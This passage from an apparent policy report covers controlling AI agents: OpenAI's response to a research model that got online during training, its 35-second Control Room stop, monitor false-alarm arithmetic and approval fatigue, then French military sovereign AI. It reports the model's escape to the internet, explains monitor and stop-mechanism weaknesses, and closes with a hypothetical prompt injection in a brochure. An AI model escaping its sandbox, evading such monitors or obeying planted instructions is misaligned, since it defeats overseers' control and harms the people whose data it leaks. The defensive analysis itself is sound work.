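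The agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before an organisation relies on them. Because an AI tester could also stray outside its task, they would allow AI testers only where one that strayed could not harm critical systems.

### OpenAI's pause and central stop

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. On 1 October, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

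OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The company plans to keep the ban until it considers its safeguards sufficient. It had already used AI agents to test the few remaining outside connections, and the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (凤凰网, 2026). This result supports the three agencies' assumption about what agents find.

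The ban removes a risk, but OpenAI also needed a faster way to end a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks its research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job directly.
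2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

Control Room applies zero trust to the model itself. It acts as the policy decision point, and the software that runs the model acts as the enforcement point. A job that had permission a minute ago must be authorized again. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system uses stored copies of earlier permissions. ANSSI found the same weakness in decision points that consult old records. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

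Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. An agent could not free itself by disabling Control Room, but an ordinary fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company evidently accepts that risk for research. A hospital or an air-traffic service would need the kind of contingency plan ANSSI recommends in R15 before making the same choice.

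If an agent has already started a program that copies files, the program can continue even after the model's further output is refused. An organisation therefore also has to stop the agent's machine and cancel the agent's passwords.

### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI hopes that these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigation.

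In a safety case for the coding agent, engineers might claim that the agent cannot reach the internet. They would support this claim by listing every connection, describing how they tested each one, and explaining what would happen if a test had missed something. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step, which is harder with a general assurance that the sandbox is secure.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Safety cases would give high assurance only if outsiders could check the evidence. A company may learn a lot from writing, reviewing and approving its own safety case, but its customers have to trust its conclusion.

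### How much an agent can do before it stops

The damage depends partly on how many actions an agent completes between its first harmful one and the stop:

actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an agent makes 30 tool calls a minute. The monitor needs 45 seconds to raise an alarm, a supervisor needs 40 seconds to decide, and the system needs 35 seconds to halt the agent. These delays total two minutes, during which the agent completes 60 calls.

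The September incident took much longer. Stan reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the model's first successful outside query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The table applies the invented rate of 30 calls a minute to that timeline and to faster versions of it.

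| Scenario | Time from first action to stop | Calls at 30 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| September timeline | 162 minutes | 4,860 |
| Same alert and acknowledgement, then a 35-second stop | 15 minutes 35 seconds | About 470 |
| Same alert, with an automatic 35-second stop | 12 minutes 35 seconds | About 380 |
| Alert after one minute, with an automatic 35-second stop | 1 minute 35 seconds | About 48 |

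A central stop would have removed most of the delay, because the alarm had worked but the halt had failed. Once an organisation has such a stop, detection becomes the slower step. Making OpenAI's 35-second halt instantaneous would prevent about 17 calls, while cutting detection from 12 minutes to one would prevent 330. OpenAI has since set jobs to stop automatically when monitoring detects internet contact, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

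Counting calls also has limits, because Alice's assistant lost the contract in only two calls. As with AEGIS, stopping the agent quickly does little to protect a single file, so in that case the control has to act before the call.

Stan describes two American bills that would make stop mechanisms compulsory. A House bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while a Senate bill would leave control of the shutdown to the companies. Experts object that large models run in many data centres, which are built to keep working when one part fails, and that a developer may not control all of them. An organisation that only uses an agent has an easier task, because it can cancel the agent's access to the organisation's mail, files and accounts without switching off the model everywhere.

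### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Stopping an agent quickly is of little use if nobody can tell which alarms are real. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about nine real alarms and 1,000 false ones each day.

- Real alarms: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

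Fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's alarms is real, even though the monitor sounds excellent, and it misses one harmful action. Checking the day's 1,009 alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full working day for more than ten people.

When harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a monitor checks about a million actions, ten of them harmful, and catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. Catching the tenth harmful action would add one real alarm, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones and raise the share of real alarms to about 8%. An organisation buying a monitor should therefore first ask how often it flags harmless work, measured on actions like the organisation's own.

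Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that AI developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for researchers to read. The three agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

### Approval fatigue

A supervisor who dismissed all 1,009 alarms unread would be right 99% of the time, and repeating that experience every day would teach them to ignore alarms. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to judge a long series of requests that are nearly always harmless. It affects approvals before an action as much as alarms after one. An official who has confirmed two hundred correct emails will probably confirm the next one without opening the attachment, and the log will still record that a person approved it.

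Adding approvers, whether people or agents, helps little if each relies on the others. It would be better to ask people for fewer approvals and check whether they still read the requests. The organisation can check this fairly easily by slipping a few harmless test cases into the queue each week, such as an email with an attachment that plainly doesn't belong, and counting how many the supervisors catch. The agencies already recommend drills, and if a supervisor misses half the test cases, that is evidence that the approval step isn't working.

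Ranking the alarms reduces the number a person has to check. Suppose software orders them by possible damage and strength of evidence, and eight of the nine real ones land in the top 100. One person can check those 100 in a little over eight hours. The ninth is among the other 909, and people might not reach it in time, so the organisation has to decide in advance what software does with the alarms outside the top 100.

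Grouping alarms by agent also helps, because a misbehaving agent often takes several suspicious steps in a row. If one agent takes all ten harmful actions and nine of them raise alarms, the supervisor needs to recognise only one of those alarms to stop it.

### Restrict first, then ask

Shutting down an agent at every alarm would interrupt about 1,000 harmless jobs a day in this example. A milder automatic response is much less disruptive. When an alarm concerns Alice's assistant, software could immediately withdraw its permission to send, delete and share but let it keep reading and drafting. The contract then stays where it is while a person investigates, and Alice loses a few minutes if the alarm is false.

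The three agencies leave room for this approach. They want organisations to write a control policy with planned responses to defined scenarios, and to build software that enforces it automatically. An organisation might use three levels:

| Alarm | Automatic response | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence, little possible damage | Log it and watch the agent more closely | None, apart from spot checks |
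| Weak evidence, serious possible damage | Withdraw permission to send, delete, share or pay | Restore the permissions or stop the agent |
| Strong evidence | Suspend the agent and cancel its passwords | Decide whether and how to restart it |

Most of the 909 low-ranked alarms would fall in the first row. The policy has to run outside the agent, because the second row is pointless if the agent can restore its own permissions.

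Reversible actions give supervisors more time. If the mail server holds each of the assistant's messages for five minutes, the two-minute response in the first calculation is fast enough to withdraw them all. A five-minute hold would have been too short in the September timeline, where the alert alone took 12 minutes. The delay must be longer than the organisation's real response time, which it can measure in drills. Deleted files can go to a folder that the agent cannot empty, and a change to a supplier's bank details can wait until the next day. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be reversed, and those are the ones worth delaying for human approval.

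Good records also make a narrow response possible. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations which cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Its framework therefore assesses how well an organisation can observe and contain an AI system. A ministry that knows which of its 40 agents read the hostile letter can suspend only those.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

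OpenAI's monitoring models examine both a model's written reasoning and its actions. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so researchers also try to detect misbehavior from the numbers the model computes internally to produce each word.

A monitor that reads the model's internal activity could be useful even if it made too many mistakes to be the sole basis for a decision. A worrying signal could move an alarm up the list or trigger a restriction that is easy to lift, while fixed rules still determine what the agent may do. A ministry that uses a model through an outside provider generally cannot read the model's internal activity and would have to rely on the provider's monitors.

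Monitoring also adds to computing costs. OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The overhead was roughly 4% in AEGIS's simulated mixed workload, but AEGIS checks recorded actions against a list of rules, whereas OpenAI uses models to judge another model's reasoning. An organisation could reasonably reserve model-based monitoring for agents that can do serious damage.

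### Attackers' agents

In December 2026 CISA also called for faster containment, but its advice concerns AI agents that attackers use against an organisation, not the organisation's own agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency had found intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Advance authorisation presumably means deciding beforehand who may disconnect a system, so that the person on duty overnight doesn't have to find a director first.

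Automated attacks shorten the time available for such decisions. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies a trend towards agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login factor, so the tighter access controls that CISA recommends would probably have helped more than any new AI defence.

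The formula for actions before a stop also applies when an attacker runs the agent, but the defender has less control over its terms. Unlike OpenAI, which can refuse to run its own model, a hospital under attack can't switch off a model that a criminal rents elsewhere, so it has to shut off the accounts, connections and machines the attacker is using. It also can't ask the agent's operator for the log.

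### Organisations harmed by someone else's agent

An outside company may be the first to notice that a laboratory's agent has escaped. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave such victims exposed.

The practices call for a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and one of the ten practices is devoted to coordinating with affected parties. The agencies also point out that an agent that breaks into another organisation's system causes an ordinary cybersecurity incident there. The victim can therefore use NIST's general guidance on responding to attacks.

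But the objection has some force, because the October document is written for the organisation that runs the agent and is voluntary even for that organisation. A small company that finds strange entries in its server log may not know that an AI agent made them, let alone which laboratory to call. Even if it finds the reporting channel, the laboratory still holds the best evidence about what the agent copied. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese financial news report.

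NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is the nearest thing to an official reply, though it came out a month before Parnes's article. It announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Future work includes sharing information about incidents, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. That list omits people and companies that never chose to use the agent. A more useful rule for them would require the operator to identify its agent, hand over the relevant part of the log and delete whatever the agent took.

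## A national deployment: language models in the French armed forces

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces (Ministère des Armées) has built its own assistant for soldiers and civil servants, partly because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to ask an outside company for the log or for permission to keep using the model. The ministry wants a sovereign deployment, in which the hosting, software and operation stay under the legal and practical control of the state that uses it.

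### The agency, the assistant and the supercomputer

The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, began work on 1 May 2024 and reports directly to the minister (Ministère des Armées, 2024). Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that AMIAD builds some products itself, commissions others, and develops others together with companies, because confidential military data cannot circulate freely (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). After decades of outsourcing, the ministry wanted its own specialists again. AMIAD had 105 staff at the time of the hearing, and a brochure from the Ministère des Armées gives a target of 300 for 2026. Rondepierre also told the committee that many military AI programmes had stayed with the DGA, the arms procurement agency.

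The assistant is called GenIAl.intradef, after Intradef, the ministry's internal network. The Ministère des Armées (2025) lists five functions: answering questions and helping draft text, summarising documents, translating, transcribing speech, and extracting text from images. *GenIAl.intradef* (Ministère des Armées, 2025) adds that a team in the ministry's administrative secretariat had worked on the platform since 2022, and that staff gained access gradually from December 2024. AMIAD adapted the chat model to the ministry's vocabulary. Both documents describe a service for all civilian and military staff, but neither gives the number of users.

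The ministry also planned to connect GenIAl to its business software and perhaps to offer specialised agents for each profession. In late 2025, AMIAD was looking for engineers with experience of agents, according to a job advert from the Ministère des Armées. If GenIAl were connected to business software, a hostile document could trigger a purchase as well as distort a summary.

AMIAD and Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models, signed a memorandum in early March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025. AMIAD steers the agreement, whose value is undisclosed. It gives the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models,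 software and services. Mistral promised to deploy its products "on France's own infrastructure", according to Marchandon, reporting for Reuters. The uses include drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, according to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*.

The ministry does not name GenIAl's underlying model in either of its two descriptions of the assistant, and GenIAl opened a year before the framework agreement, so it may not run on a Mistral model.

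Asgard is a classified supercomputer for AI at Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just outside Paris. It is separate from GenIAl, which uses computers installed on Intradef. The Ministère des Armées (2024) ordered Asgard from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American company, and the French telecoms company Orange. It has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearance maintain it. The armed forces and defence companies can use it to process confidential data and to train or adapt models. The minister at the time gave its classification as "secret défense" (Lecornu (2024), in *Ordre du jour*). It opened in September 2025, according to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans.

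### What the ministry has not made public

The ministry's announcements contain few details about security. They say that Asgard is offline and that cleared staff maintain it. They describe GenIAl as "secure and sovereign" and mention Artemis.IA, a secure platform on which the ministry deploys AI services. They do not say what GenIAl logs, who can read those logs, how it handles hostile documents, who can stop it, or how it performed in security tests. At the parliamentary hearing, Rondepierre declined to discuss AMIAD's cyber projects because the details were secret.

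Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of filters would help an attacker get past them. But high assurance requires evidence that someone outside the project can check. A cleared evaluator from another part of the state could do this without making the details public, by attacking the assistant, inspecting its logs and reporting to the minister. The operator describes the assistant as secure, but the announcements don't establish whether anyone has evaluated it this way. The AI Act's logging duties don't cover purely military systems, so the ministry also has to set its own rules for records.

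### What sovereign control covers

A server in France can still depend on a foreign company. To find out how much control a state has, it helps to examine five things separately:

- Location determines who can physically reach the machines. Asgard stands on French soil.
- Ownership determines who may keep using the machines and the model. A ministry that holds a copy of the model file is in a much stronger position than one that rents access to it.
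- Foreign legal reach depends on whose courts and government can give orders to the supplier. An American company's server in Paris may still be subject to American law.
- Operation covers who holds the administrator passwords, installs updates and repairs faults.
- Replacement depends on whether the ministry can change suppliers without rebuilding everything around the model.

Asgard does well on location and operation but less well on replacement, since an American company helped supply it. The US could presumably use an export order to delay spare parts or a successor, but it could not easily switch off an offline machine that French staff maintain.

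The DGA is trying to make replacement easier. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the agency is reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to use open architectures, into which the ministry could fit AI from start-ups or from AMIAD. Ease of replacement could matter more for sovereignty than a supplier's nationality, because a ministry locked into one French company would still have little choice if that company failed, raised its prices or was sold.

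In June 2026 the ministry named defence AI an "essential security interest". According to *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026), the ministry must control the dependencies it accepts, which is a more realistic aim than avoiding them altogether. In practice, the designation affects purchasing, because EU law allows exceptional procedures for such interests, which can reduce delays from months to weeks. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, so an assistant that summarises memos would probably not qualify.

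Addad, Blanchette and colleagues, in a 2026 paper from the defence company Thales, define sovereignty more broadly to include national rules, economic independence and influence over international standards. Writing from a supplier's perspective, they argue that sovereign AI can also be exported, which would help pay for its development, and that suppliers need customers' operational data to improve their models. But they also propose that the supplier provide secure training tools so that the country can retrain the model on data the supplier never sees, which would help any buyer. A buyer should also check that it could still retrain the model if the supplier withdrew.

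### SecNumCloud and the offline site

ANSSI grants the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet its security requirements. These cover technical matters such as encryption and access control, as well as the provider's exposure to foreign law. For example, the provider must have its headquarters in the European Union, and non-European shareholders may hold only limited stakes.

In R14, ANSSI recommends a SecNumCloud service for an AI system in a public cloud if the data is sensitive, if the system's effect on the organisation's work is critical, or if its users are not trusted. A defence ministry's assistant would usually meet the first condition, and often the second.

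But R14 applies only to a public cloud, which ANSSI defines as hosting on the internet that several customers share. GenIAl runs on the ministry's own cloud inside Intradef, so the relevant recommendation is R11, which requires hosting that matches the project's security needs. SecNumCloud qualification also covers the hosting service but not the assistant running on it, so a qualified provider could still host an assistant with the same kind of flaw as EchoLeak.

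An offline installation is more isolated than a SecNumCloud service, which customers reach over the internet and the provider's staff operate. Asgard has no internet connection, so if a model there wrote a stolen secret into a web address, no browser could send it to the attacker's server. An internal network does not necessarily give the same protection. The ministry has explicitly ruled out an internet connection for Asgard, but in describing GenIAl it has said only that the assistant is on Intradef.

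Even an offline site has to take in software updates and documents, and staff have to take results out. Each transfer could allow an attack or a leak. An attacker who hides instructions in a report does not need a live connection if an analyst later carries the report inside.

### Nineteen days without two models

Supporters of sovereign AI gained a strong example in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Organisations that relied on those models lost them for 19 days because of a US government decision. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the episode that October.

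Four days after the withdrawal, the French minister David Amiel presented a plan to spread sovereign AI tools across the whole administration. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's case came up in the interview, and that the state forbids its staff to use services such as ChatGPT and requires them to use a French model instead.

For an army, the timing of such a withdrawal matters more than its length. Losing a drafting assistant for nineteen days is a nuisance in peacetime, but a staff that plans with an American service could lose access during an operation that Washington opposes, just when it has the most work and the least time to return to older methods. The contingency plan that ANSSI recommends in R15 would reduce the damage but would not restore access to the model.

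Confidentiality is the other main argument. A staff officer's questions can reveal plans even if each document is harmless. An outside provider that received forty requests about one foreign port in a week would know that the navy was interested in that port, and so would any government that could compel the provider to hand over data. Confidential computing can make such access much harder, but the customer still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

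In June, any model file on the ministry's own machines would have kept working, including one that an American or Chinese company had published for download. The ministry needed to have the file, but the episode doesn't show that the model must be French. A French supplier helps afterwards with updates, repairs, and a contract under French law. A downloaded foreign model could also contain backdoors from its training, though a French one isn't automatically free of them.

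### The price of the national route

The strongest models in late 2026 come from American companies, so the ministry gives up some capability if it refuses them. The loss may be small for translation or summarizing meeting notes. It could be larger for agents, because security designs such as multi-CaMeL generally reduce task completion more for weaker models. A ministry with a weaker model may therefore have to choose between a safe agent and one that finishes its work. It could measure this reduction by running its model on its own tasks with and without such a design.

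Cost is harder to judge. Parliament's defence committee heard in 2025 that the ministry planned to spend more than €2 billion on AI by 2030, but that figure includes weapons, research and the supercomputer. Three government inspectorates (IGF, IGAS, IGA, 2026) found that ministries still develop general assistants separately, including GenIAl, so the French state pays for similar work more than once. The armed forces have better reasons than most ministries for a separate system, but each ministry that builds its own also has to test and repair it.

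National projects can take years and struggle to attract foreign partners. Arcadia, an AI-assisted command system intended as a French alternative to the American company Palantir, will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). It has so far failed to win European funding because it seemed too French (La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels*, 2026). A proposed amendment in the Assemblée nationale takes a wider view of sovereignty and would give priority to command AI designed, developed and operated in France or another EU country.

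Patches also take longer to reach an offline site. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers, but at a site like Asgard someone has to bring in each patch, check it and install it. Suppose the supplier needs two days to write a patch and the site needs ten more to approve it. The site then runs the flawed version for 12 days, six times as long as a cloud customer. Outsiders have a harder time reaching a flaw on an offline site, so the delay is acceptable for many flaws, but much less so for one that a document can trigger.

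The most serious objection is that local hosting does nothing to stop prompt injection. This is a routine danger for GenIAl because people use it to translate and summarise documents that somebody else wrote. Sovereignty protects the ministry against its suppliers and the governments behind them, but the ministry still needs the same controls against hostile documents as everyone else.

### GenAI.mil: a commercial alternative

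The US military gives its staff access to commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Almost two months after launch, the Pentagon counted more than a million unique users, and five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. The Pentagon has also announced that it is adding Grok and ChatGPT for unclassified work, a French technology site reports in *Le Pentagone fait appel à Grok et à ChatGPT à des fins*.

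The number of users shows how quickly an army can introduce a commercial product, although one-time and daily users count equally. It provides no evidence about security. Because the platform offers several assistants, staff can switch if one company withdraws. France's agreement with Mistral does not by itself provide that choice, although nothing reported about the agreement prevents the ministry from using other suppliers too.

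France could not get the same result by buying the same models, because it would have much less control over them than the Pentagon does. The suppliers are American companies under American law, and the US government forced the June withdrawal. The French ministry could still use foreign models for public documents and keep its own for sensitive ones. That would give staff better tools for some tasks, but they would have to sort every document correctly, and the rule that Imperatrice describes currently conflicts with this approach.

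### Controls for each layer

The table lists proposed controls for a sovereign military assistant that can use tools. It draws on ANSSI's guide, the Thales paper and the earlier cases, and does not describe how GenIAl works.

| Layer | Traceability | Compartmentalisation | Continuous supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Log every administrator's login and every file that staff bring in | Use GPUs reserved for the assistant, on a network with no internet connection | Raise an alarm if a machine tries to contact an unapproved address, and cut it off |
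| Model | Record the hash of the model file with each answer | Train only on texts that every user may read | Compare the file with its approved hash every day, and stop the model if they differ |
| Orchestration layer | Log the user's request, the full prompt and the source of each passage | Block sending and sharing once outside text enters a session | Let the duty team halt any session from a central control |
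| Tools and data | Attach the user's identity and an expiry time to each tool call | Check the user's rights before a file reaches the model | Suspend a tool when a session exceeds its limit on files |
| Assurance layer | Keep copies of the log's latest hash with another department | Give auditors accounts that system administrators cannot change | Slip harmless test attacks into the week's work and count how many the supervisors catch |

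National control makes the controls in the first two rows much easier to enforce, because the ministry owns the machines and can inspect the model file. But a hostile document can pass through both layers without breaking a rule. The orchestration layer and the tools have to block any harmful action the model then takes, and the assurance layer has to show that they do.

This affects what the ministry should buy. According to Army Recognition, Mistral offers assistants and custom agents as well as models. If one company supplies both the model and the orchestration layer, the ministry can't easily replace the model, and one mistake by that company can weaken several rows at once. The ministry would be wiser to own the orchestration layer, or at least its rules and logs, and treat the model as replaceable.

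Addad and colleagues propose similar controls: signed logs, an inventory of software and AI components, orchestration on the customer's premises, and rules written as code that switch the system to a safe mode after a violation. They also want updates to work offline. These requirements are sensible, but Thales has an interest in selling tools that meet them, so the ministry should have someone else test the tools.

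### One officer's request

In a hypothetical example, Hélène, a major on a naval staff, is preparing an exercise and needs a summary of two internal reports and a foreign port operator's brochure. The brochure contains a hidden instruction to copy the exercise timetable to a folder that outside contractors can read, and to give the depth of the main berth as 11 metres instead of the 9 metres stated in the visible text.

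1. A clerk brings the brochure onto the offline network through a checking station. The hosting layer logs the file and who brought it in. A virus scan finds nothing, because the brochure contains only words.
2. Hélène makes her request. The orchestration layer logs it and gives the assistant permission to read documents on her behalf for 20 minutes.
3. The assistant searches for related files. The database releases the two reports and withholds a third, which belongs to an intelligence office she has no right to consult.
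4. The brochure carries a label marking it as outside text. As soon as it enters the prompt, the orchestration layer removes the assistant's permission to send or share anything.
5. The model follows the hidden instruction and asks to copy the timetable. Hélène may read the timetable, so her rights alone would not prevent this. The orchestration layer refuses because of the label, logs the attempt and raises an alarm.
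6. A supervisor on duty halts the session, opens the full prompt and finds the hidden line. Searching the logs for the same file shows that two other officers have used it, and the supervisor warns them.
7. Hélène already has the summary, which gives the depth as 11 metres. Every layer has worked as designed, and the figure is still wrong.

The label protected the timetable, and would have done so with either a French or an American model. Keeping the network offline would not have protected it, because the contractors' folder was on the same network.

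No control in the table checks whether a sentence is true. The supervisor's warning makes Hélène suspicious of this summary, but a hidden line that only changed the depth would not have triggered one. The assistant could show the relevant page of the brochure beside each figure, so she can compare them in a few seconds. The ship needs ten metres of water, so she has to make that comparison before she sends the plan.
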